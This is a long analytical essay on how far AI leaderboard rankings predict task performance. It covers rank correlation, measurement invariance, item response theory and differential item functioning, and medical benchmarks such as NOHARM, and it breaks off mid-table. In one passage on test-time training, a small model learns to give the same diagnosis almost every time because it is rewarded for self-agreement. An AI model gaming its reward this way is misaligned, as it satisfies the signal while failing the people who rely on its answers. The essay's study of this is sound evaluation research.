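*CoEval* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among six models in four domains. The average Kendall's τ between domains (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.19, so about 60% of pairs kept their order from one domain to another. The top model in the pooled ranking was the best in only one domain. Six models make only 15 pairs. They also included small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so range restriction (a narrow spread of ability among the models tested) probably explains part of the disagreement.

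Much of the disagreement between rankings may also come from differences in training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The original rankings contradicted each other, even on benchmarks meant to capture similar skills. Once every model had received the same training for each benchmark, the ranking on one benchmark carried over well to others. This is encouraging for a law firm that plans to train a model on its own documents, provided it can find a ranking made that way. A firm that uses models without further training has only the contradictory rankings to rely on.

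The worst result comes from a competition in which teams built AI agents to maintain industrial equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the teams' public scores with their scores on hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment. On the planning track, the rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. On the execution track, where agents had to carry out a fixed plan, it was −0.13 across 13 teams. The public leader in execution fell from 73% on the public scenarios to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

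But the execution figure is weak evidence. Each set had only 11 scenarios, so the leader's drop amounts to three scenarios, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Every team also had to use the same model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the competition compared the software that teams wrote around it. Using one model is an extreme way to remove differences in general ability, and it means the competition can't show how well a leaderboard predicts the order of two different models.

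### Ranking by predictive validity

An overlapping team has proposed building the transfer test into the leaderboard. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging rankings by their predictive validity, measured as the correlation between systems' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on cases outside it.

The paper suggests three increasingly difficult tests of a ranking. The easiest checks the ranking on a random part of the benchmark that was held back. A harder one ranks systems on every type of equipment but one, then checks the ranking on the type left out, so a ranking made on chillers, for example, has to hold for hydraulic pumps. The hardest changes the requests without changing the underlying task, for instance by rewording them, renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. In one maintenance benchmark the paper cites, switching to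 the vaguer requests an operator might make cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%.

A correlation belongs to a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank an individual system. For that they propose a score:

PV = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores

The instability is the standard deviation of the system's rank across the three tests, and the spread is the interquartile range of its scores on individual scenarios. They would choose the weights α, β and γ using the mildest test, so that PV predicts ranks on the other two as well as possible. Oddly, a system whose rank improves on unfamiliar equipment loses as much for instability as one whose rank worsens by the same amount.

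Patel and colleagues have not yet run the experiment, but they say they would drop their objection to ordinary leaderboards if, for example, the rank correlation reached 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. That standard is reasonable for a leaderboard as a whole, but when two rivals are 0.2 standard deviations apart, a correlation of 0.85 gives the leader only about a 59% chance of staying ahead. All three tests are also limited to one family of industrial benchmarks, and the paper has no data connecting its rankings to results in a working plant.

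### What large and small gaps can support

Whether a gap counts as large depends partly on the benchmark. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that turns records of real agent deployments into benchmarks, compared nine models on 107 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3%. The two models' 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between their scores runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, and Opus came first in 99.9% of 5,000 resamples. The next four models were within about two points of each other, and resampling couldn't distinguish them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, likewise advises reading its rankings as broad tiers.

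A secure lead of this kind is evidence that one model is better on the benchmark. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, judges a way of choosing models by how much worse the chosen model performs than the best candidate. A buyer could use the same measure to decide how far to rely on the lead for another task.

If r = 0.64 and two models are 0.2 standard deviations apart on the leaderboard, a buyer who always picks the leader loses an average of 0.37 standard deviations on the target task, compared with always picking the better model. Flipping a coin would lose 0.44, so the leaderboard helps only slightly. With a gap of two standard deviations, picking the leader loses just 0.06.

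If target-task scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect test of both models would therefore improve the buyer's score by an average of 3.7 points when the gap is small and 0.6 when it is large. The buyer should shortlist both of two close rivals and test them on the target task. When the gap is large, a buyer with little at stake can reasonably skip testing the lower-ranked model. A clinic might still want to test both, because a 12% chance of picking the worse one is high when errors can kill, and because even a huge gap doesn't show that the better model is good enough.

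## Whether a benchmark measures the same thing in different models

A model can lead another on a benchmark by more than sampling error would explain and still be the weaker model, if the benchmark is easier for it than for other models of equal ability. Adding questions of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't correct this bias, just as weighing a parcel ten times doesn't correct a scale that reads two kilos too high.

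Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty when testing people. A word problem about cricket is easier for a child who plays the game than for one who is equally good at arithmetic but has never watched a match. If half the questions on an arithmetic exam were about cricket, average marks would be a poor guide to whether English or American children were better at arithmetic.

### Meredith's definition

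A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against judging AI systems by tests designed for people, and they use the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X is the score and F is its distribution, meaning how likely each score is. A group could be all the models from one developer. If the equation holds, knowing who made a model doesn't help predict its score once its ability is known. One developer's models can still score far above another's on an invariant test, as long as the whole difference comes from ability.

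In practice researchers often check a simpler, linear version:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

This is the same factor model of benchmark scores, but the intercept and loading may differ between groups. Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to those of the level before it.

| Level | What the groups must share | What a researcher can then compare |
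|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which abilities | The general structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences in ability within each group, such as the gain from one version of a model to the next |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average ability in different groups |
| Strict | The variance of the errors | Raw scores, including how much they vary at a given ability |

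Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) note in *Plausible but Not Valid* that scores from two language versions of a questionnaire are not directly comparable if the versions lack even configural invariance. Leaderboards rank models from different developers by raw score, so they need at least scalar invariance. Strict invariance matters too, because a model with more erratic scores is more likely to reach the top by luck.

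### How the weaker model can lead

Suppose a model's benchmark score is its intercept plus 10 times its ability. Model A has an intercept of 50 and an ability of 1.0, so it scores 60. Model B has an intercept of 54 and an ability of 0.8, so it scores 62, two points more than Model A despite its lower ability.

Suppose that on the target task each model scores 20 points plus 30 times its ability. Model A gets 50 and model B gets 44, so a buyer who followed the leaderboard would choose model B and lose six points.

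The loadings are equal in this example, so metric invariance holds. If the next version of model B scores 64 with the same intercept, its developer can conclude that ability has risen by 0.2, but can't compare that 64 with model A's 60.

Nobody could detect the problem from the total scores alone. A score of 62 fits an intercept of 54 and an ability of 0.8 as well as it fits an intercept of 50 and an ability of 1.2. Separating intercept from ability requires outside evidence, such as anchor items, the psychometric term for questions that researchers have good reason to think are equally hard for both models.

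### What raises an intercept

Leaked test questions are the simplest reason a benchmark might measure different things in different models. If a model could answer 60% of the questions unaided, and its training data contained the answers to a random 5% of them, it would score 5 + 0.95 × 60, or 62%. The leak raises the intercept by five points and lowers the loading slightly. It therefore helps weak models more than strong ones, which would have answered many of the leaked questions anyway.

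The position of the correct answer can also favor one model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the open model Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One got 109 right and the other 113. The lower-scoring version did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. An answer key with more A's would have reversed their order.

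Some of this comes from how evaluators score open models. They may compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each option, instead of reading an answer the model writes. In a separate test of 18 models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that performance depended more on which option was correct when they scored the letters than when they scored the text.

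They also estimated how much these tendencies contributed to the scores of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Two models were only 14 correct answers apart out of 5,761, but removing the estimated contribution moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. This is partly because the ranking is so crowded that a small change in score moves a model many places. The adjustment could also have removed some real skill along with the bias, because questions whose answer is "Yes" may differ in content from those whose answer is "No".

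Practice on similar tasks is harder to classify. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry. If training on legal material raises a model's accuracy on the law questions by 10 points, its overall MMLU score rises by about 1.3 points. The same improvement in chemistry would add only 0.2 points. It would be odd to conclude that training on law makes a model more intelligent than training on chemistry does. Because developers train their models on different data, Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume invariance between language models, though they still think leaderboards are useful as contests.

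### Item response theory

A researcher who suspects that some questions favor one group has to look at individual answers. Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models for the chance that a given test-taker gets a given question right. Epoch AI's index uses the same S-shaped curve for whole benchmarks. For single questions there are three common versions, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

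- one parameter: P = σ(θ − b)
- two parameters: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- three parameters: P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of getting it right by guessing. In the one-parameter version, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. With a discrimination of 2, the chance is 88%, and if a quarter of guesses also succeed, it is 91%.

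The one-parameter version gives the same ability estimate to two models that answer the same number of questions correctly. The two-parameter version gives more weight to correct answers on questions with high discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates.

IRT provides a way to look for differential item functioning, or DIF, which occurs when a question is easier for one group than for another at equal ability. A difference in accuracy isn't enough, since the better group should do better. The test needs an extra term:

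P = σ(η − b + δ)

Here η is what the model's estimated abilities contribute, and δ is the advantage or disadvantage that its family has on this particular question. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when δ is zero. If δ is 0.4 for Llama models and −0.4 for Qwen models, a Llama model has a 60% chance and an equally able Qwen model has a 40% chance. If one question in ten were like this and the rest were neutral, Llama models would gain a lead of two percentage points on the whole benchmark that doesn't reflect ability. If as many questions favored Qwen by the same amount, the effects would cancel.

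Researchers usually estimate ability from the same questions they are checking for DIF, so an advantage spread evenly over all of them looks like higher ability. In the example above, DIF analysis would miss Model B's four-point advantage if every question contributed equally to it. DIF shows only that a benchmark favors a group on some questions relative to others, so a benchmark with no DIF could still be unfair.

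### Five benchmarks with the uneven questions removed

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) examines whether DIF affects rankings in practice. Zheng and Yang used models' answers to individual questions from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, and two commonsense benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Each benchmark had between 1,267 and 14,042 questions and results for 1,823 to 5,000 models. Most such models are variants that individuals and companies have made from a few open models and uploaded. Zheng and Yang used the models' names to sort them into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

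They split the uploaders into two equal groups, so that nobody's models appeared in both. In one group, they estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels, then measured how much the families still differed on each question. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences and used them to rescore the other group's models. Then they swapped the groups. Because the groups were separate, no model influenced the choice of questions for its own test.

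Dropping half the questions for any reason will reorder some models, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random halves of the same length for comparison. These halves and the low-DIF half all kept the original mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so any extra reordering in the low-DIF half should come from its lower DIF.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ between rankings on the full benchmark and on the low-DIF half was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. But the results were very different for near-ties, which are pairs from different families with scores at most one percentage point apart.

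| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed in the low-DIF half | Reversed in a typical random half | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random halves reversed as many near-ties as the low-DIF half did. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point predicted which model would lead on the low-DIF questions barely better than chance. Larger leads reversed less often. Among all pairs up to five points apart, 7% to 24% changed order in the low-DIF half on the first four benchmarks, compared with 2% to 6% in the random halves. These figures include the near-ties, so pairs close to five points apart must reverse less often.

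Zheng and Yang show that the order of two models with close scores from different families often depends on which questions the benchmark's designers happened to include, even when the subjects and difficulty stay the same. A reversal doesn't show that the original order was wrong. Zheng and Yang say the low-DIF half is not a better test, and the questions they dropped may measure something useful.

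Only part of the effect comes from differences between model families. Near-ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than in the random halves, so questions with high DIF evidently differ from the rest in other ways too. Near-ties between models of different families reversed more often still, by a further 6.7 to 18.0 points depending on the benchmark.

The size of the effect also depends on how ability is estimated. When Zheng and Yang used a more conventional form of IRT, the difference from the random halves fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. It stayed statistically significant on the same four benchmarks, so the existence of the effect is more certain than its size.

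WinoGrande is the exception, and the reason is unclear. It's by far the shortest of the five, and even using a random half of its questions reversed about a third of the near-ties, so an additional effect would be hard to see. But the reversal rates were also almost the same for pairs up to five points apart, at 10.6% and 10.3%, so noise among the near-ties can't be the whole explanation. The same WinoGrande questions tended to favor the same families in both halves of the uploaders, but perhaps those advantages mostly cancel out in the total score.

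To find out what the uneven questions had in common, Zheng and Yang also had two language models label features, such as reasoning about space and time, in 250 of them and in 250 similar questions with less DIF. No feature clearly distinguished the two sets. No model family benefited on every benchmark, either. For example, switching to the low-DIF questions raised the average score of Gemma models by 2.0 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.5 on HellaSwag. A buyer therefore can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting a fixed amount from every model in a family.

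### The same questions in other languages

A clinic in Tanzania that needs a model that works in Swahili may have only an English leaderboard to consult. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether questions keep their statistical properties when translated. They gave 250 school math problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and a 400-question version of MMLU in 7 languages to 103 models. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Dhar and colleagues then fitted all three versions of IRT to each language separately.

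Difficulty was the most stable property across languages. Kendall's W measures this agreement and is 1 if the questions rank in the same order in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the math problems, W was about 0.54 for difficulty in the one-parameter version. In the three-parameter version, it was 0.41 for guessing and only 0.18 for discrimination, so a question that separated strong models from weak ones in English often did so poorly in another language.

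The test for differential item functioning (DIF) used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the remaining math problems and 31.8% of the remaining MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder relative to English than the anchors implied. In Swahili, the MMLU figure was 69%. These percentages exclude the anchors, so the average shares for the whole tests would be lower, about 36% for math and 24% for MMLU if none of the anchors had shifted.

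This DIF differs from the kind Zheng and Yang studied because the groups are languages and the same models take every version. If a question is harder in Swahili by the same amount for all models, their scores fall but their order doesn't change. That undermines an adequacy claim based on English scores, but not necessarily an order claim. Changes in discrimination also affect the size of the gap, since the same difference in ability can produce a large score gap in one language and a small one in another.

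Questions picked in one language ranked the models fairly well in another. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter version to pick the most informative half of the questions in one language. They then compared the models' ranking on that half in another language with their ranking on the full test in that language. For models they had not used to pick the questions, the typical rank correlation was 0.95 for math and 0.88 for MMLU. The MMLU figure fell to 0.73 with the three-parameter version, which describes each question in more detail. Question difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and the social sciences. That is mildly encouraging for hospitals, but less so for work that depends on local institutions, such as law.

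### Giving every model the same preparation

Evaluators can try to remove differences in models' prior training on similar questions, instead of correcting scores for them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the study in which equal training made contradictory rankings agree, takes this approach. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained every model on up to 50,000 examples of the same kind of question, used separate questions to pick the best of three training runs, and then tested the model. This required 1,464 trained models.

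After a little training, the average Kendall's τ between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component explained 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. Much of what looks like specific ability in these models therefore seems to be a difference in practice that training can remove.

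This fits an older finding that image classifiers kept much the same ranking on a new version of ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, even though their accuracy changed. According to Sühr and colleagues, such rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data. Language models have learned from different data, and giving them equal training before the test partly makes up for this.

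But the ranking after training measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which includes both what a model could already do and how well it learns from examples. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the high agreement doesn't show that training two closely matched models equally would establish which is better.

The method also needs a training set, which many benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practices on that question and is rewarded for getting it right. It then practices on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, answering each one many times and earning a reward whenever it gives its most common answer.

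To check whether training on test questions without the answers amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a set of math problems and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions. After such training, the correlation between the models' ranks on two math benchmarks, one of them multiple-choice, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

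Practice sometimes changed scores substantially. A base version of Llama 3.2 solved 0.6% of a set of competition problems before the practice and 40.5% after it. A version with extra reasoning training started at 50.0% and scored 46.3% after the same practice, so its lead shrank from 49 points to 6. The starting scores came from other papers, so differences in prompts and settings may account for some of the change. However, versions of Qwen that had learned from the answers of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage after practice.

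Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a benchmark of hospital cases, in which the model reads the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports and gives a diagnosis. Google's Gemma-3-1B first scored 21.9%, worse than random guessing, and rose to 42.3% with the method. The larger MedGemma-3-4B, which Google built for medical use, rose from 69.4% to 86%. The gap between them shrank only from 47.5 points to 43.7. Here unfamiliarity with the task had lowered both models' scores much more than it had changed the gap between them.

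On such a benchmark, the method needs the single known answer. When Wang and Heckel skipped the stage that uses it, one small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it was rewarded when its answers agreed with each other. In their example, the full method takes about 7 times as much computation as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for training on a separate dataset. It doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where agreement among several answers is a poor sign that they are right.

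### A buyer who uses the model as it comes

Many buyers will never train the model they choose, so a lead that comes from practice may still be worth paying for. A law firm benefits if model B is better at contract review, even if the only reason is that its developer trained it on contracts. Preparing all the models equally before testing them would remove the advantage the firm wants. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say that testing models as they come remains the right way to judge whether they are ready to use.

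Some practice helps a model on the benchmark but not on the job. Learning to put an answer in the format that the scoring program expects, or to choose among four options, raises a model's score without helping it spot a dangerous contract clause. Other practice helps with both, and a leaderboard doesn't separate the two. If a lead disappears after equal preparation, it came from a difference in practice, but the buyer still doesn't know whether that practice would help on the target task.

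Rankings after equal preparation could help not only buyers who plan to train a model themselves, but also someone whose task is so unusual that no developer has trained for it, since models' earlier training on other tasks should matter less there. This second use is speculative. All 24 benchmarks in the original study were established ones, and both studies measured agreement between rankings after training, so neither shows that the ranking predicts which model does best on an unfamiliar task without training.

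Both methods also require either the model's weights or a training service from its developer, because they change the model. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make such training easy. A buyer choosing between the newest models from Anthropic and Google is therefore unlikely to find a ranking made with either method.

### Bias or skill

Critics could argue that DIF analysis mistakes real skill for bias. If Qwen models are better at algebra than Llama models with the same overall ability, algebra questions will show DIF in favor of Qwen, and a researcher who removes them will make the benchmark worse. Luo and colleagues describe two Llama-based models that were only seven correct answers apart on all of BIG-Bench Hard. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction, which look like differences in skill.

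Zheng and Yang tried to allow for this by estimating many abilities instead of one. Their main analysis accounted for 8 to 128 separate patterns of strength and weakness, depending on the benchmark, before looking for family effects. They acknowledge that some real differences in skill may remain. In half of their checks, predictions were still most accurate at the largest number of patterns they could try.

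Allowing for more abilities can't fully answer the objection, though, because a researcher who allows for enough of them can describe any advantage as an ability, even a tendency to pick option C on multiple-choice questions. Whether an advantage is bias depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Knowledge of contract law distorts a measure of general reasoning, but a law firm would want a model to have it, while no buyer would want a model that tends to pick option C.

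The objection is a good reason not to delete questions just because they show DIF, but it doesn't justify using a small leaderboard gap to predict performance on specialized tasks. Even if the questions that put model B ahead measure real skill at algebra, that gives a hospital little reason to prefer model B.

### Too few models

Most of these methods were designed for exams with thousands of human candidates and perhaps a hundred questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) write that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may be skewed or fall into clusters, whereas standard estimation tools assume the conditions of human testing. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so the two-parameter version would need 24,064 numbers to describe them. Zheng and Yang had complete results on it for 1,823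 models.

The shortage is worst for the models buyers care about most. Each model's answer to a question provides at most 0.25 units of statistical information about δ, so with five models in a family the standard error is at least 1/√(5 × 0.25), or about 0.9. An advantage of 0.4, enough to turn a 50% chance into 60%, would be undetectable. With 500 models the standard error could be as low as 0.09, but no developer has 500 frontier models. The thousands of open models provide less information than the same number of independent models would, because many are derived from a few originals.

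Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, gets around the shortage of data by treating each benchmark's average score as a single observation. Six benchmarks and 3,792 models provide enough data to estimate how strongly each benchmark reflects a common ability. But average scores can't show which individual questions favor a particular model family.

Leaderboards tend to publish only total scores, so outsiders often can't check the questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that evaluators should release the results for every question, since nobody can diagnose a faulty benchmark without them. A buyer comparing two commercial models could then at least see which questions account for the gap and whether those questions relate to the buyer's work, without needing results from other models or an estimate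 of ability.

### Whether the task needs the ability

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and built a competition math test that measured the same ability in the same way in every model, a hospital wouldn't know how much model A's lead over model B on that test mattered for sorting patients' messages by urgency. The lead would reflect a real difference in mathematical ability, but its importance would depend on how much the sorting task relies on that ability. If the task relies on it only a little, model B could make up for the lead by understanding slightly better how patients describe chest pain.

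A benchmark can also fail every test of invariance and still rank the better model first. If model B leads a medical exam only because it practiced on thousands of similar questions, but that practice also taught it to recognize a heart attack, a hospital should choose model B. Tests of invariance use only answers to the benchmark, so they can't show whether the practice taught more than exam technique. To find out, someone has to test both models on patients' messages.

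## Evidence from medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have directly compared models' general scores with the harm their advice could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), using a benchmark of real requests from doctors to specialists for advice about a patient. In 2026 they released a heavily revised version with newer models and a different score.

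### Rating harm action by action

For NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), Wu and colleagues drew 100 cases from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed enough details to protect the patients. For each case, they listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, sensible or not, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

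A rating of 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means doing it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and anything between 3 and 7 is uncertain. A model can do harm by omission, when it fails to recommend something the patient needs, or by commission, when it recommends something dangerous. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

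In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue treatment with the cancer drug nivolumab after a serious reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving her drugs to prevent another reaction, then going ahead with a slower infusion. Both models identified the reaction as severe, but Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one because of the next step it suggested.

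The 2025 version weighted mild, moderate and severe harm 1:5:25, and the revision uses 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues picked the new weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models. That is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A five-point gap in the score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm to patients.

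### What general scores predicted

The 2025 version scored 31 models on three measures. Safety reflected how often and how badly a model's advice could hurt someone, Completeness reflected how many of the appropriate actions it recommended, and Restraint reflected how well it avoided recommending unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues compared these scores with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, Arena (then called LMArena) and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

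| Pair | Correlation | Variance explained | 95% interval with 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 37% | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Safety and Arena | 0.64 | 41% | 0.37 to 0.81 |
| Restraint and MedQA | 0.51 | 26% | 0.19 to 0.73 |

Completeness had no clear correlation with any of the benchmarks.

A general score explains about two-fifths of the variance in Safety, based on the squared correlations. The rest comes from specific abilities and noise, and with only 100 cases there must be a fair amount of noise. The intervals are also wide. Arena might explain anywhere from 14% to 66% of the variance, so its correlation of 0.64 doesn't establish that it is a better guide than GPQA Diamond, which has a correlation of 0.61. The true uncertainty may be larger still, because only models with scores on both tests count. If only 20 of the models had Arena scores, the interval for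 the correlation would run from 0.28 to 0.84.

Three measures and three benchmarks make nine possible correlations. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would still be 37%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by nine, which lowers it to about 0.6%. Both Safety correlations would meet this threshold with either 31 or 20 models. The correlation between Restraint and MedQA would meet it with 31 models but not with 20, so the evidence for it is weaker.

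If the general scores of the models on a hospital's shortlist were only a quarter as spread out as those of the full set, range restriction would reduce the correlation between general and medical scores from 0.64 to about 0.20. Even with a correlation of 0.64, a model with a small lead in general score has only a 55% chance of scoring higher on the medical task.

The result for Completeness is more worrying than it looks, because omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in the 2026 revision. General scores must partly predict severe omissions, since these also lower Safety scores. But a model's style and instructions also affect how thorough its answers are, and therefore its Completeness score. When Wu and colleagues explicitly asked general models for complete recommendations, the models' scores improved.

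The revision doesn't repeat the correlations, and the old ones may not apply to it because it concentrates on 20 recent models and replaces the three measures with a single score, F1. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate and R is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended, both weighted by severity.

A newer comparison should be possible because ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, runs a public leaderboard. According to its *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, developers submit a model, ARISE runs the tests automatically, and people review the results before publication. Anyone could compare those scores with Arena ratings or the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison would be most useful if it covered only the current leading models.

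Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. The revision reports a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on the two sets. At that correlation, a model with a small lead on the public cases would have a 67% chance of also leading on the private ones. This is the easiest kind of prediction, because the cases came from the same hospital and the same automatic grader scored them. Still, 70 private cases were enough to show that models perform fairly consistently on consultations, so noise in the NOHARM scores alone is unlikely to explain why their correlations with general scores are only about 0.6.

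### Clinical tools and general models

In the revision, between 2.9% and 24.6% of a system's answers could have led to severe harm if a doctor had followed them exactly. The four systems with the lowest rates were all clinical retrieval tools, which search medical articles and guidelines and write an answer from what they find. They also had higher F1 scores than the four best general models with all three prompts Wu and colleagues used.

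General leaderboards rank models rather than medical products, so a hospital that relied on them to choose products might never have considered these tools. Part of the tools' advantage comes from the software and reference library around the model, which a general score for the underlying model wouldn't reflect.

The revision found no statistically significant difference in severe-harm rates among the four tools. Even so, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) advertises the company's tool as ranking first, with an F1 score of 86.15% and the 2.9% severe-harm rate. A benchmark made for the target task, like a general one, can rank the top tools in a meaningless order.

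Researchers at the hospital system NYU Langone reached the opposite conclusion about clinical tools, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians. The answers were graded on correctness, completeness, avoidance of harm and clarity.

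According to AMBOSS, OpenEvidence was also tested on NOHARM, so differences in the products tested don't fully explain the disagreement. NOHARM requires a full plan and penalizes every missing step, whereas many of the physicians' questions were probably narrower. The products may also have changed between the two studies. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a tool labeled as medical is better or worse than a general model.

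### Rankings by specialty

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases across 38 specialties. The cases came from online medical communities, where verified physicians had answered the original questions. Software turned each physician's answer into a list of about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 checked whether a model's answer met them.

GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2% and was among the strongest models across specialties. Models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, hematology, and lung and critical care had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so a hospital could reasonably use results in one of these specialties to shortlist models for another. Pathology and radiation oncology correlated less with the other specialties, so a strong result in general medicine is a weaker predictor of performance in those two fields.

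Some of that weakness may be noise from small samples. Gastroenterology has 375 cases, urology 210 and psychiatry 205, but the other 35 specialties average only about 56 each. The wide range of ability among the 38 models, from GPT-5.2 to ones that scored about 6%, also inflates the high correlations.

The best general models beat the best medical model. Baichuan M3, built for medicine, scored 25.6%, far behind GPT-5.2 and slightly behind Grok 4.1 at 28.3%. But Baichuan M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%, so Yan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that general models "consistently outperform" medical ones. GPT-OSS 120B, a general model that anyone can download, also beat Gemini 3 Pro, with 25.0%. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the strongest general models of its time, so a buyer who ranked these three models by reputation would probably have put them in reverse order.

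The grader, GPT-4.1, may have favored the top-scoring models because they were also made by OpenAI. Its case scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54) in a sample of 50 cases. Wu and colleagues checked for the same problem on NOHARM by using Claude and Gemini as graders, and OpenAI's models still did best. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.2's lead.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in the 100 worst answers from each of six models. Missing or outdated knowledge accounted for 0% to 17% of them, while failing to consider the particular patient accounted for 35% to 48%. For example, a model might recommend the usual drug for a condition to a patient who can't take it. If that classification is right, a test of medical knowledge would miss much of what separates good advice from bad.

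### Medical training without a general gain

KMed-31B shows how much a model's medical scores can change while its general scores stay the same. The South Korean company NAVER made it by giving Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, extra training on medical questions and simulated consultations. The main test was HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written criteria for judging the next reply. The scores below are for the versions that answer without a long reasoning stage.

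| Test | Gemma 4 31B | KMed-31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
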